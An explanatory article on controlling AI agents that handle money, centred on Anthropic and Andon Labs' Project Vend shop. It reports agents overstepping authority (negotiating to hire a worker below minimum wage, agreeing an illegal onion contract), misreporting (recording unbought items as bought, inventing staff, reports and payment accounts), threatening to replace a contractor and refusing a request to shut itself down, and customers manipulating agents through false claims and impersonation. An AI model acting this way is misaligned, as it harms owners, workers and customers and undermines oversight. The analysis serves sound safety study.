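# AI control for autonomous economic agents: what the shopkeeper experiment showed and what safe deployment still needs

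## What is an autonomous economic agent, and how was the AI shopkeeper set up?

An autonomous economic agent is a program, built on a language model, that buys, sells, sets prices or makes agreements without a person deciding each step. Examples include shopping assistants that complete purchases for customers and programs that run shops. An agent can lose its owner's money or commit the owner to a bad deal, so a company that deploys one needs a way to limit what it can do. Researchers use the term AI control for measures meant to keep an agent's actions within limits even if the model's judgement or intentions are poor.

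Much of the public evidence on how these agents behave comes from Project Vend, an experiment that began in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot send an email or look up a bank balance. It becomes an agent when a programmer connects it to software that can do such things and lets the model's output direct that software. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the two founders of Andon Labs about a simulated vending business, describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools. A tool is a function that the software carries out on request, such as searching the web or changing a price.

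On each turn of the loop, the software sends the model a text containing the goal, a description of each tool and the record of events so far. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search for wholesalers of Dutch chocolate milk, the software runs the search and adds the results to the record. It then sends the longer record back to the model, which produces the next request. The model itself does not change between turns, so only the text carries information from one turn to the next.

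In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the founders said that when the model replies without calling a tool, their software inserts a message reminding it to use its tools and continue. A reminder like this can keep an agent working for weeks without a user prompting it, whereas a chatbot stops after each answer and waits for its user.

Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory and software that runs the loop around a model its scaffold. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolds can behave very differently. Andon Labs kept its scaffold light to measure the model rather than the software around it. Someone who only wanted a profitable vending machine would probably build it differently. Petersson suggested restrictions that would leave the model fewer decisions. The owner could limit the agent to a fixed list of products,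 or have it settle on purchases that reliably sell and leave only a few slots for experiments.

The scaffold also has to work within the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of their simulated runs, Backlund and Petersson passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens, somewhat over 20,000 English words, of a history that could reach 2,000 messages. They therefore gave the agent tools for keeping notes: a scratchpad for free text, a store that files each entry under a label, and a database that can be searched by meaning. These notes are a limited form of memory, because a fact that is no longer in the context window can affect the agent's next action only if the agent wrote it down at the time and looks it up at the right moment.

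### Spending, pricing and promising

An agent is economic if its actions change who owns or owes what. It can spend money, set prices, make promises and negotiate terms. Spending and pricing normally go through a tool, so software can check the request before it takes effect. Promises need no special tool, because any agent that can message customers can offer a discount or name a delivery date. The customer will expect the owner to keep that promise, whether or not the law requires it. Negotiation adds another difficulty because the other party wants a better deal, and their arguments enter the same context window as the owner's instructions.

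Owners can restrict these powers in two ways. The first is a soft limit, a rule given to the model in words, which the model may forget, misread or be talked out of. In Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent roughly how many items would fit in the machine and in storage, and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". The model had to decide what counted as excessive, and customers could give it plausible reasons to make an exception.

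A hard limit is a bound that software or a payment system enforces outside the model. In the same interview, Petersson described one of Andon Labs' agents trying to buy five items at around $500 each when its account held about $1,600. The system returned an error. Nobody could have changed that result by persuading the model, because the check compared two numbers that the model did not control. But a balance check only prevents overdrawing, so the agent can still spend every dollar it has.

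### The shop in the lunchroom

Andon Labs had already tested models for Anthropic when it chose to test one on running a vending business. Backlund explained that the firm wanted to measure whether a model could gather resources over a long period, and that a vending machine was about the simplest business available. Even a well-run online shop can go unnoticed, but people walk past a vending machine in a good spot. The founders built the simulation first. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, they recalled then proposing a physical version to Anthropic, partly because they expected vandalism in a public place. They built the first version in about three days, reusing most of the simulation's code and replacing the simulated parts with real ones.

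*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's report for the *New Yorker*, describes the shop as a squat dormitory fridge fitted with an iPad, plus some stackable baskets, next to the drinks in Anthropic's lunchroom. Customers served themselves, checked out on the iPad and could pay through Venmo, a payment app. The first phase lasted about a month. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

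The shopkeeper was a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general-purpose model. The experimenters named it Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. Anthropic had not trained the model for shopkeeping or added sophisticated filters against manipulation, according to *Project Vend* (2025), the company's December account of a later phase with newer models and more agents.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, gives the fullest description of the first phase and includes part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included a starting balance, a name and email address, and the locations and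 capacities of the machine and storeroom. It described Claudius as a "digital agent" and instructed it to be concise. People at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, and Claudius could ask them questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius that it did not have to stick to ordinary office snacks.

The printed excerpt contains a goal and a minimum balance, but no minimum margin, no rule about discounts and nothing about who could give Claudius orders. An owner hiring a human shopkeeper might also leave these out and rely on the shopkeeper's common sense. The experiment partly tested whether a model would fill the gaps in the same way.

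Claudius had five kinds of tool:

- a real web search, for finding products and suppliers
- email, for requesting physical work and writing to wholesalers
- notes, for information such as current balances and projected cash flow, since the full history of the shop would have overflowed the context window
- Slack, the workplace messaging service, for talking with customers
- control over the prices in the checkout system

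The email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and Claudius had no indication of this. Andon Labs therefore had two roles in the shop, openly as hired labour and covertly as supplier. Lewis-Kraus calls the rerouting of messages to wholesalers a precaution, and it worked, because no outside company could receive an ill-judged order directly from the agent. Because of the rerouting, the first phase also offers little evidence about how an agent would deal with suppliers seeking their own profit.

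Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the project, follows a typical order. An employee asks Claudius on Slack for Swedish candy. Claudius searches for it, writes to wholesalers about supply and cost, and sets a price. The employee agrees, and Claudius orders the candy. When it arrives, Claudius asks Andon Labs for help, and someone there collects the candy, brings it to the office and loads the machine. Claudius then messages the employee, who picks up the candy and pays.

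The founders expected Claudius to study sales figures, restock what sold and occasionally try a new snack, not to handle orders like this one. But any employee could make requests, complain or haggle over Slack, which made the shop more like a personal buying service. Anthropic conceded that its staff were not typical customers, since they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

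Petersson and Backlund disagreed about how much this weakens the experiment as a guide to ordinary trade. Petersson thought an office full of AI researchers was probably less realistic than the simulation, at least as a model of a machine whose customers do not know an AI runs it. Backlund was less sure, and expected people to test any agent they could chat with. Petersson seems right about estimating normal profits, but Backlund's point matters more for safety, because a shop open to the public has to withstand even its most determined customers.

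### What Claudius could do alone

Claudius had wide freedom to decide and much less power to act. The table sets out the division in the first phase.

| Action | Who decided | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products and suppliers | Claudius | Claudius, by search and email |
| Changing a price at the checkout | Claudius | Claudius, directly |
| Quoting a price or granting a discount | Claudius | Claudius, on Slack |
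| Promising an item, a service or a delivery date | Claudius | Claudius made the promise; people had to fulfil it |
| Buying stock | Claudius, subject to a person's agreement | Andon Labs |
| Restocking and inspecting the machine | Claudius, on request | Andon Labs, for a fee |

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines at several companies, describes much the same arrangement. The agents chose what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, while staff helped with ordering and physical work and kept the final purchasing step. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, which was a hard limit, so its purchases needed human approval. That approval was fairly relaxed. Backlund said the firm generally let the agent buy what it wanted and would step in if, for example, somebody had manipulated it into ordering a $6,000 titanium cube. The agent's "bank account"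 was an entry in Andon Labs' own database, so Claudius held no credentials for a real one.

These safeguards applied only to buying. A person had to approve the purchase of a metal cube, but Claudius could then sell it at any price or give it away without approval. These unchecked sales and giveaways caused a good deal of the shop's later losses.

### Why Anthropic ran the test

Anthropic said it ran the experiment because it lacked data on how well AI can work for days or weeks without help. It already studied how people use AI assistants for individual tasks, but a model's economic value also depends on this longer work, which a short conversation cannot test. A small shop is a cheap way to test it. The daily tasks are easy, but doing them consistently is hard when stock, cash and customers' requests keep changing. Anthropic thought that failure would count against handing management to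 AI in the near future, while success would point to new kinds of business and raise questions about jobs.

The experiment also had a safety purpose. Anthropic wanted to see how far the skills needed to run an honest shop had developed, because the same skills would let an agent raise money for a criminal or acquire its own resources without human oversight. The founders of Andon Labs expect companies to remove human checkers once agents work a thousand times faster than they do, and want to find the resulting problems early, in places where little is at stake. Lewis-Kraus adds that people at Anthropic were also curious about what Claude was "like".

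### Commercial use in late 2026

By the end of 2026 agents were buying from real shops, though rarely. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completed from finding the product to paying for it, on the network of online merchants that Forter serves. Between 26 and 30 November there were 197 times as many of these orders as in the 2025 peak season, an increase only possible from a tiny base. Forter sells services to those merchants and has an interest in the trend. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, and in the week of 23 November a fifth of agent orders went through a commerce protocol, a shared technical standard for transactions between agents and shops. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba,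 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. On the selling side, Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that agents were already running real businesses, hiring staff and managing supply chains, although his own firm is among the few to have tried this in a physical shop.

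## What does "AI control" mean for an agent that handles money?

A refund tool capped at $50 is a simple example of AI control, because the cap holds even if the agent judges badly or has the wrong aims. Requiring a person to approve every purchase the shop makes is another. Claudius had a check like this on its stock purchases but almost none on its sales.

People easily confuse control with better models, honest models and managers who read the accounts, because all four make a shop safer. Each fails in different circumstances, so an owner who confuses them may think the shop is protected when it is not. An invented example helps show the difference.

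### Three bad refunds

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $50 for damaged goods without asking anyone. A customer writes that a $40 box of chocolates arrived melted, and the agent pays at once, although the same customer has already reported melted chocolates twice this month. The agent had the authority to pay and was trying to serve the shop, so this is a failure of competence. A more capable model would probably have asked for a photograph. Control cannot improve the agent's judgment, but the $50 limit caps how much the shop can lose on each refund.

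Now suppose the customer asks for $120, to cover the chocolates and a spoiled birthday party, and the agent pays. The refund might be good business if the customer spends thousands of dollars a year. Control failed either way, because the owner had kept decisions of that size for herself and nothing stopped the payment. If the $50 rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's prompt, the owner was relying on the model's judgement.

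A refund can also be dishonest. Suppose the shop refunds only returned goods, and the agent records the chocolates as returned although it knows that nobody has sent them back. It does this because its training has led it to pursue customers' approval more than the owner's interests. That is a failure of alignment, the degree to which a model aims at what its developers and users want. A more capable model could make things worse by writing a more convincing record. Control helps if the refund tool relies on evidence the agent cannot alter, such as a barcode scan in the storeroom. The false record would then release no money, though it would still be in the books.

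In practice, an owner may not know which kind of failure she is seeing. Andon Labs found it hard to tell whether its agents were deceiving, forgetting or hallucinating, which means confidently inventing facts. In practically every apparent case of deception, an agent made something up to please a customer. This is a good reason to want control, because the storeroom scan works the same way whatever caused the false record.

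An agent's capability is also separate from how much it is allowed to do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and recommends measuring it apart from capability. Capability can be uneven. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break an Andon Labs purchasing agent. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but when it received dozens of simultaneous requests, it recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. An owner impressed by the first result might have given the agent more autonomy than its bookkeeping justified.

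### Control and oversight

Regulators often require "human oversight" of AI without making clear what it involves. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish it from control in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They describe control as operational, acting before or during an action to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance. It detects failures, corrects them or gives people an incentive to avoid future ones.

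In the refund case, the $50 cap in the payment tool is control, and so is a rule that a person must approve anything larger. The owner exercises oversight when she reads the refund ledger on Friday, finds the $120 payment and writes to the customer. Setting the cap at $50 rather than $30 is also oversight, because it is a policy decision. So is hiring testers to try to talk the agent out of money before the shop opens, since testing finds weaknesses but doesn't fix them. An automatic alarm for unusual refunds is oversight too, but it prevents a loss only if someone can then freeze the payment, which is control.

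Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a human quality inspector on an automated production line can count as overseeing the line from outside or as a control within a larger system of people and machines. The same is true of the Andon Labs staff who placed Claudius's orders. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, provided that it states what the check is for and how it works. For a shop owner, it matters more whether the check comes before or after an action takes effect.

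Checking a transaction afterward can be enough if mistakes are easy to undo. Banks detect some fraud only after a payment has gone through, and then reverse the payment. A shop can cancel a store credit or an undelivered order, but it probably can't recover goods that a customer has taken home.

Manheim and Homewood count both a system prompt and training that makes a model refuse certain requests as control, because both act before any output appears. This definition seems too broad for a shop, because a prompt cannot force the model to comply, and the owner needs control most when the model misreads the prompt.

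More usefully, they say that control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge as events happen. If the context changes or nobody has confined the system's scope, they think designing limits to prevent failure becomes impossible. Someone can set limits in advance for a machine that sells twenty fixed snacks, but not for everything done by a shop that will consider any request on Slack.

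### Mistakes and manipulation

In AI safety research, "AI control" often means keeping a system safe even if the model deliberately works against the people overseeing it. Manheim and Homewood use a wider sense that includes simpler systems and "more prosaic risks". The wider sense suits commerce, where the recorded failures have mostly come from agents that made mistakes or gave in to customers. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that its agents often tried to expand into new markets, as a growing business would, but that it had seen none refuse a shutdown or try to collect sensitive information from customers. Lichtenberg reported that the purchasing agent in the 2026 test at Fortune refused when a tester asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, although that request came from a customer, not from the firm that ran the agent.

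Manipulation resembles deliberate sabotage in that someone has a reason to look for gaps in the agent's limits. An agent that makes errors will run into a gap only by chance, and perhaps rarely, but a customer who can profit from one has a reason to seek it out, use it again and tell colleagues. Limits for a shop therefore have to withstand a determined person even if the model has no hidden aims, and the owner can set them without first settling whether it does.

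### What an owner has to limit

An owner has to limit what an agent spends, what obligations it takes on, whom it deals with, what information it discloses, what it says and what authority it has over people.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for someone could also drain the account. An agent running a shop can also give away value through discounts, refunds and store credits. In the later phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager with the title of CEO. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem largely solved, so a useful limit has to cover everything the agent can give away.

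An agent's promises can cost a business more than its purchases do, without changing the bank balance. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, one of Andon Labs' agents offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of them. The agent agreed, then let the customer pay the $1,000 bill with the new credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. A spending cap would not have stopped the deal, because the agent spent nothing.

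Some obligations are also illegal. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree with a customer on a price for 400 pounds of onions and settle the difference in January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onions were worth only $260, so a size limit would probably have allowed the contract.

An agent can choose the wrong counterparty before anyone mentions a price. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked another of Andon Labs' agents, which ran a vending machine, for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted a licensing enquiry to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the email failed human review and was not sent.

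Disclosing confidential information is harder to repair than overspending, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. A shop's agent may know what each customer buys and what the stock cost, and a haggling customer would like to know the cost. Mitchell and colleagues warn that outsiders could hijack agents to extract confidential information, and that agents may share it even when the people who set their goals acted in good faith.

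An agent's false statements can do harm even without a transaction. When Petersson asked one agent who kept its prices fair, it described a pricing team of four that did not exist and, when he pressed it, gave their names. Another agent running on the same model invented the findings of a safety inspection and a link to the supposed report. A customer or an insurer might act on a report like that.

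An agent's authority over people needs its own limit because much of the harm from a mistake falls on the worker rather than the owner. Claudius began negotiating to hire a staff member as its security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Luna, an agent running a San Francisco store called Andon Market, recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

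Software can check a payment against a limit and a recipient against a list. The statements an agent makes to customers all day are much harder to check, because a rule would have to tell false statements from true ones and binding promises from friendly remarks.

### Must a person stay in the loop?

Andon Labs thinks people cannot supply the missing judgement for long. *Andon Labs*, the firm's profile in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The firm wants control that works in organisations where no person approves decisions. In a recruiting notice, also published by Y Combinator, it predicts that by 2027 the only software anyone will need around a model is the safety protocols to "align and control" it.

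The main reason is competition. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they expect companies to drop human checks for efficiency. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson has since warned established companies about rivals with no people in them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, also wrote in a 2024 paper that organisations may have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to competitors that do.

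Laws might not prevent AI from running companies. Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, observes that a company could hire a human frontman to sign the papers while AI made every decision. Many founders may prefer to stay in charge, he adds, but one founder who would rather start 100,000 businesses at once is enough. If competition is going to remove human checks, any safety that depends on them will go too, so it would be sensible to look for replacements now.

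This is a serious argument for building controls that need no approver. It is a much weaker argument for removing the approver, because a forecast of what companies will do does not show what they should do. Byrnes concludes from it that keeping AI under human control would be an unprecedented challenge, if it is possible at all.

Andon Labs also keeps people involved in its own shops. Customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, and the sales failed only because a person handled the final purchase. The firm then said it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain its models and controls could withstand such attempts. It employs Andon Market's workers itself, and it promised in its launch announcement, quoted by Blooloop, that "for now" nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone. Backlund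 said the store was partly meant to let people decide whether they want AI managers at all, Moneywise reports.

On the other side, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people hand to an AI agent, the greater the risks to them, and that people must always be able to say "no". They cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also call responsible human oversight crucial.

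Neither paper's ban would cover a shopkeeper like Claudius. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" only for systems that write and run their own code beyond the constraints people have set, while Adewumi and colleagues use it for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. People chose Claudius's goal and tools. But the reasoning behind the bans still applies, because a person may know something the agent doesn't. For example, two agents approved the onion contract, which a bystander happened to know was illegal.

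Outsiders also have a claim, since they never agreed to take part. The programmer Willison (2026) objected to Andon Labs' café in Stockholm after its agent sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen and sent suppliers repeated "EMERGENCY" emails to correct its own orders. He considers it unethical to take up people's time this way and thinks such experiments need human operators in the loop.

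*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, responds to the argument that competition will push companies to give up human oversight. Its author found it tiresome to approve a coding agent's every command and began giving blanket permission, so he accepts that step-by-step approval works poorly. He proposes giving agents access only to what each task requires and having people review important proposals before anyone carries them out. Banks and hospitals already give up speed for safety. If a factory takes months to build, a week spent reviewing the plans adds little delay.

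That last point carries over to only part of a shop's business. An agent can grant a discount in seconds, and a customer will not wait a week for an answer. Hiring, dismissals and unusual contracts are rarer and slower, and their consequences are harder to undo. The case for human authority over these decisions looks stronger, because a small shop could review every one without becoming much less competitive. But the reviewer has to exercise real judgement. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves a predetermined decision gives an automated process only a "veneer" of human oversight, and an Amazon security executive makes a similar complaint about inattention in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026).

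### How tight should the limits be?

Anthropic ended its account of the second phase by saying that guardrails must be general enough to cover behaviour as varied as its agents', but not so restrictive that they destroy the economic value of using an agent.

The onion contract shows why this is difficult. A rule against onion futures wouldn't hurt the business, but it also wouldn't stop the next strange contract. A rule against fixing any price for later delivery would cover more cases, but it would also block prepaid special orders, which were much of what Claudius's customers wanted. Requiring approval for every promise would catch nearly every problem, but the agent would then only be drafting messages for a person to send.

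An owner can ease the problem by running a separate copy of an agent for each task. The copy that answers questions about stock then needs no power to issue refunds, and the owner can set tight limits on the copy that issues them. Understanding AI notes that an employer can rarely restrict an employee this narrowly, because the same person does many tasks in a week.

Some of the trade-off remains even for refunds. Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a month, 180 of them for $20 or less, and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take the owner ten hours. If she reviews only the larger ones, she spends one hour and risks at most $3,600 a month on the other 180. But the number of small claims will rise once customers learn that the agent pays them readily, so she also needs a monthly cap on the refunds it can approve without her. In a month when false claims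 use up the cap, honest customers will have to wait for her to review their requests.

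## What went wrong in the shop, and what did the second phase fix?

Claudius lost money in its first month. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it would not hire the agent if it were going into the office vending business, but thought better tools, clearer prompts or a more capable model could fix most of the mistakes. It tried all three over the following months. By December the shop was making a profit, although customers could still persuade the agent to do things most human shopkeepers would refuse.

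Some of Claudius's early mistakes came from poor judgement, and others from customers who manipulated it. It also invented facts and was sometimes confused about who had the authority to make decisions. These problems need different remedies. Showing an agent what its stock cost will help if it doesn't know that it is selling at a loss, but much less if it knows and wants to please the customer anyway.

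### Bad bargains

A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online in the US. Even after paying for delivery, the shop would probably have kept most of the difference. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind when deciding what to stock. Finding the drink should have been easy, since Claudius had quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for Dutch chocolate milk.

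It rarely adjusted prices to demand either. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

The shop lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee asked, half in jest, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and colleagues soon wanted metal objects of their own. Novelties like these can carry a high margin, but Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch, an order that would have been reasonable at a higher selling price.

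Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur who would hear a request and consider stocking the item if five other people asked for it too. Claudius instead tended to do whatever each customer asked. Petersson attributes this to the model's training as an assistant, and Anthropic gives much the same explanation. That explanation fits the cubes well but not the Irn-Bru, which an obliging assistant would have ordered at once, so some of the bad bargains were probably failures to notice an opportunity.

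### Customers who haggled

Customers on Slack talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, a shop has to price its goods a third above cost just to break even.

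One employee questioned the discounts. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten the plan, since Anthropic found learning and memory a serious weakness in the first phase, and better notes would help with that. Or it may have remembered the plan and made an exception for the next customer who asked politely, which better notes would not prevent.

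Some customers lied to Claudius. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's new models. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, he described how a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by telling it that it had already promised a discount. A human shopkeeper would usually remember making such a promise, or ask to see it in writing.

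Claudius did refuse when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. This is probably because developers train their models hard to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a request for a cheaper snack looks like an ordinary chance to be helpful. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well on safety tests will also protect the shop's money.

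### Invented facts and the blue blazer

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist, although it had a real one and no customer had tricked it into naming another. This error is more awkward than a bad price, because a customer who follows the instruction has done nothing wrong and may still expect the goods.

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. According to Futurism, it also complained of the firm's "unprofessional language and tone". One of the founders suggested that Claudius had hallucinated a phone call and added that the firm had no main office. Claudius insisted that it had gone there in person to sign the original contract, and gave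 the address as 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its private notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had altered it to believe it was a real person. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and returned to normal business.

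Anthropic does not know what set this off. The experimenters had misled Claudius in small ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack, but Anthropic does not claim that this was the cause. Graham told CBS News that his team still could not explain the blazer. Anthropic also reasonably warns against predicting an economy full of such crises from one case. Its more serious worry is that many businesses might come to depend on agents built on similar models, which could then go wrong for similar reasons.

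An agent relies on its notes for older events, so it may later read an invented entry, such as the one about the meeting, as fact. Claudius's false memory happened to lead it back to work, but a false memory of a supplier's promise or a customer's payment could have done lasting harm.

Claudius was also confused about authority during the episode. It thought Andon Labs, which was helping to run the experiment, was a contractor it could replace. This confusion did little damage in the first phase because Claudius had no manager or staff and could not email outsiders.

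(Retellings of the shop's story often include an angry email to the FBI about a $2 fee. A model wrote that email in a simulation, before the shop opened, and it never went out.)

### Better records and compulsory checks

The second phase began gradually. Through 2025, Anthropic moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, added new tools, and rewrote its instructions. The shop also grew, with a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

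One of the new tools was a customer relationship management system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Claudius could check it when a customer mentioned an earlier promise. That could stop the $200 trick from working if Claudius had recorded its real promises and checked the record.

Anthropic also changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. In the first phase, Claudius had to find out or remember the cost before it could tell whether a price made sense, and it had not done so with the cubes. Even with the change, Claudius could still ignore the figure and sell below cost.

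A third tool created payment links, which let Claudius collect the money before ordering anything. If a customer asked for an odd item and then lost interest, the shop would no longer have to pay for it. The links should also have made Claudius less likely to invent another Venmo account, because the software supplied the payment details. Of the new tools, this one came closest to removing an opportunity for error rather than just warning about it.

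Claudius also got a web browser for checking prices and delivery times and comparing suppliers, a tool for making feedback forms, and a way to set itself reminders. It still could not pay for anything itself.

Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled simultaneous conversations. In the first version, a single agent might face ten Slack threads at once and jump between ten half-finished orders as messages arrived. The firm split it into parallel branches, each with its own context for one thread. The branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper. The problem had not gone away by June 2026, when Petersson told Fortune that an agent of this kind was very good at a single task but became "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

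Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was to instruct Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying to requests for new products. Claudius had been more or less guessing, and had offered low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic described the change as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic.

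Anthropic describes this as "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did so by prompting, so the check was still a soft limit that Claudius could in principle skip. It seems to have worked because nobody had much reason to argue against it. Customers who want a discount will press for one, but few will try to talk a shopkeeper out of looking up the wholesale price, especially when they don't know it is happening.

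A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks, with its own tools for placing designs on products and ordering them. Its best seller was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, using figures read off Anthropic's charts, puts the margin on the stress balls above 40% and the loss on hats with the shop's own brand at about 50%. Anthropic wasn't sure why the hats had sold so cheaply. It still considered Clothius a success, and thought the clear division of work helped because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

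The shop's results improved only partly because the agent got better. Even some of the tungsten cubes made money in the end, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself.

### Seymour Cash

Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius under an AI manager, a CEO named Seymour Cash. Petersson said they prompted Seymour Cash very hard to put profit first because Claudius was not doing so. The manager had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel, where the two discussed strategy.

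Seymour Cash took a stern tone. In one message it congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue, said all financial decisions needed its approval and forbade any price with a margin under 50%. It also reviewed progress towards a third-quarter target of $15,000. The shop had taken $2,649.20, so $12,350.80 remained, but Seymour Cash gave the figure as $12,287.25. The error is small, but checking the shop's figures was a large part of the manager's job.

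Anthropic reported these changes after the manager arrived:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Requests for lenient treatment that the manager refused | More than 100 |
| Requests for lenient treatment that it approved | About eight for each refusal |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

If Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests, it must have approved more than 800, or nearly nine in ten. Discounts fell, but the rise in refunds and credits could easily have cost more than the shop saved by discounting less. If the shop buys a mug for $12 and prices it at $20, it still makes $3 after a 25% discount. If it refunds the full price and the customer keeps the mug, it loses $12. A $20 store credit is little better, because the customer can spend it on another $20 of goods.

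Anthropic published these changes as proportions, without the number or value of discounts and refunds, so the net effect is unknown. The company suspected that the business had started to make money in spite of the manager. The manager was also not the only cause of the fall in discounts. Anthropic says that better prompts helped, and that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

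The two agents also wasted time chatting, sometimes all night, in increasingly exalted language. In one exchange, Seymour Cash celebrated "eternal transcendence" after 12 hours and 47 minutes in which, by its own account, it had made $527. More forceful prompting eventually stopped this.

Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report gives another example. The report removed names and locations from its cases, but it describes a deployment much like this one, with two operating agents under a CEO agent. Customers were asking for refunds, which staff had to process by hand, and the staff had not replied for about half an hour. The CEO agent called the delay a nuclear "payment apocalypse" and filled its records with pointless notes and tasks in the same style. The firm found that in extreme cases this kind of escalation made agents stop using their tools efficiently.

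### Why the checklist beat the boss

A price check gives Claudius a fact from outside the conversation. If a supplier charges $12 for a mug, Claudius sees that price when it writes to the customer, however friendly the customer has been. Most of Seymour Cash's information, by contrast, came from Claudius. Backlund told Latent Space that the two usually ended up holding the same view after enough messages. The manager would begin by insisting on margins, Claudius would explain that this customer was in a difficult situation, and the manager would agree to an exception.

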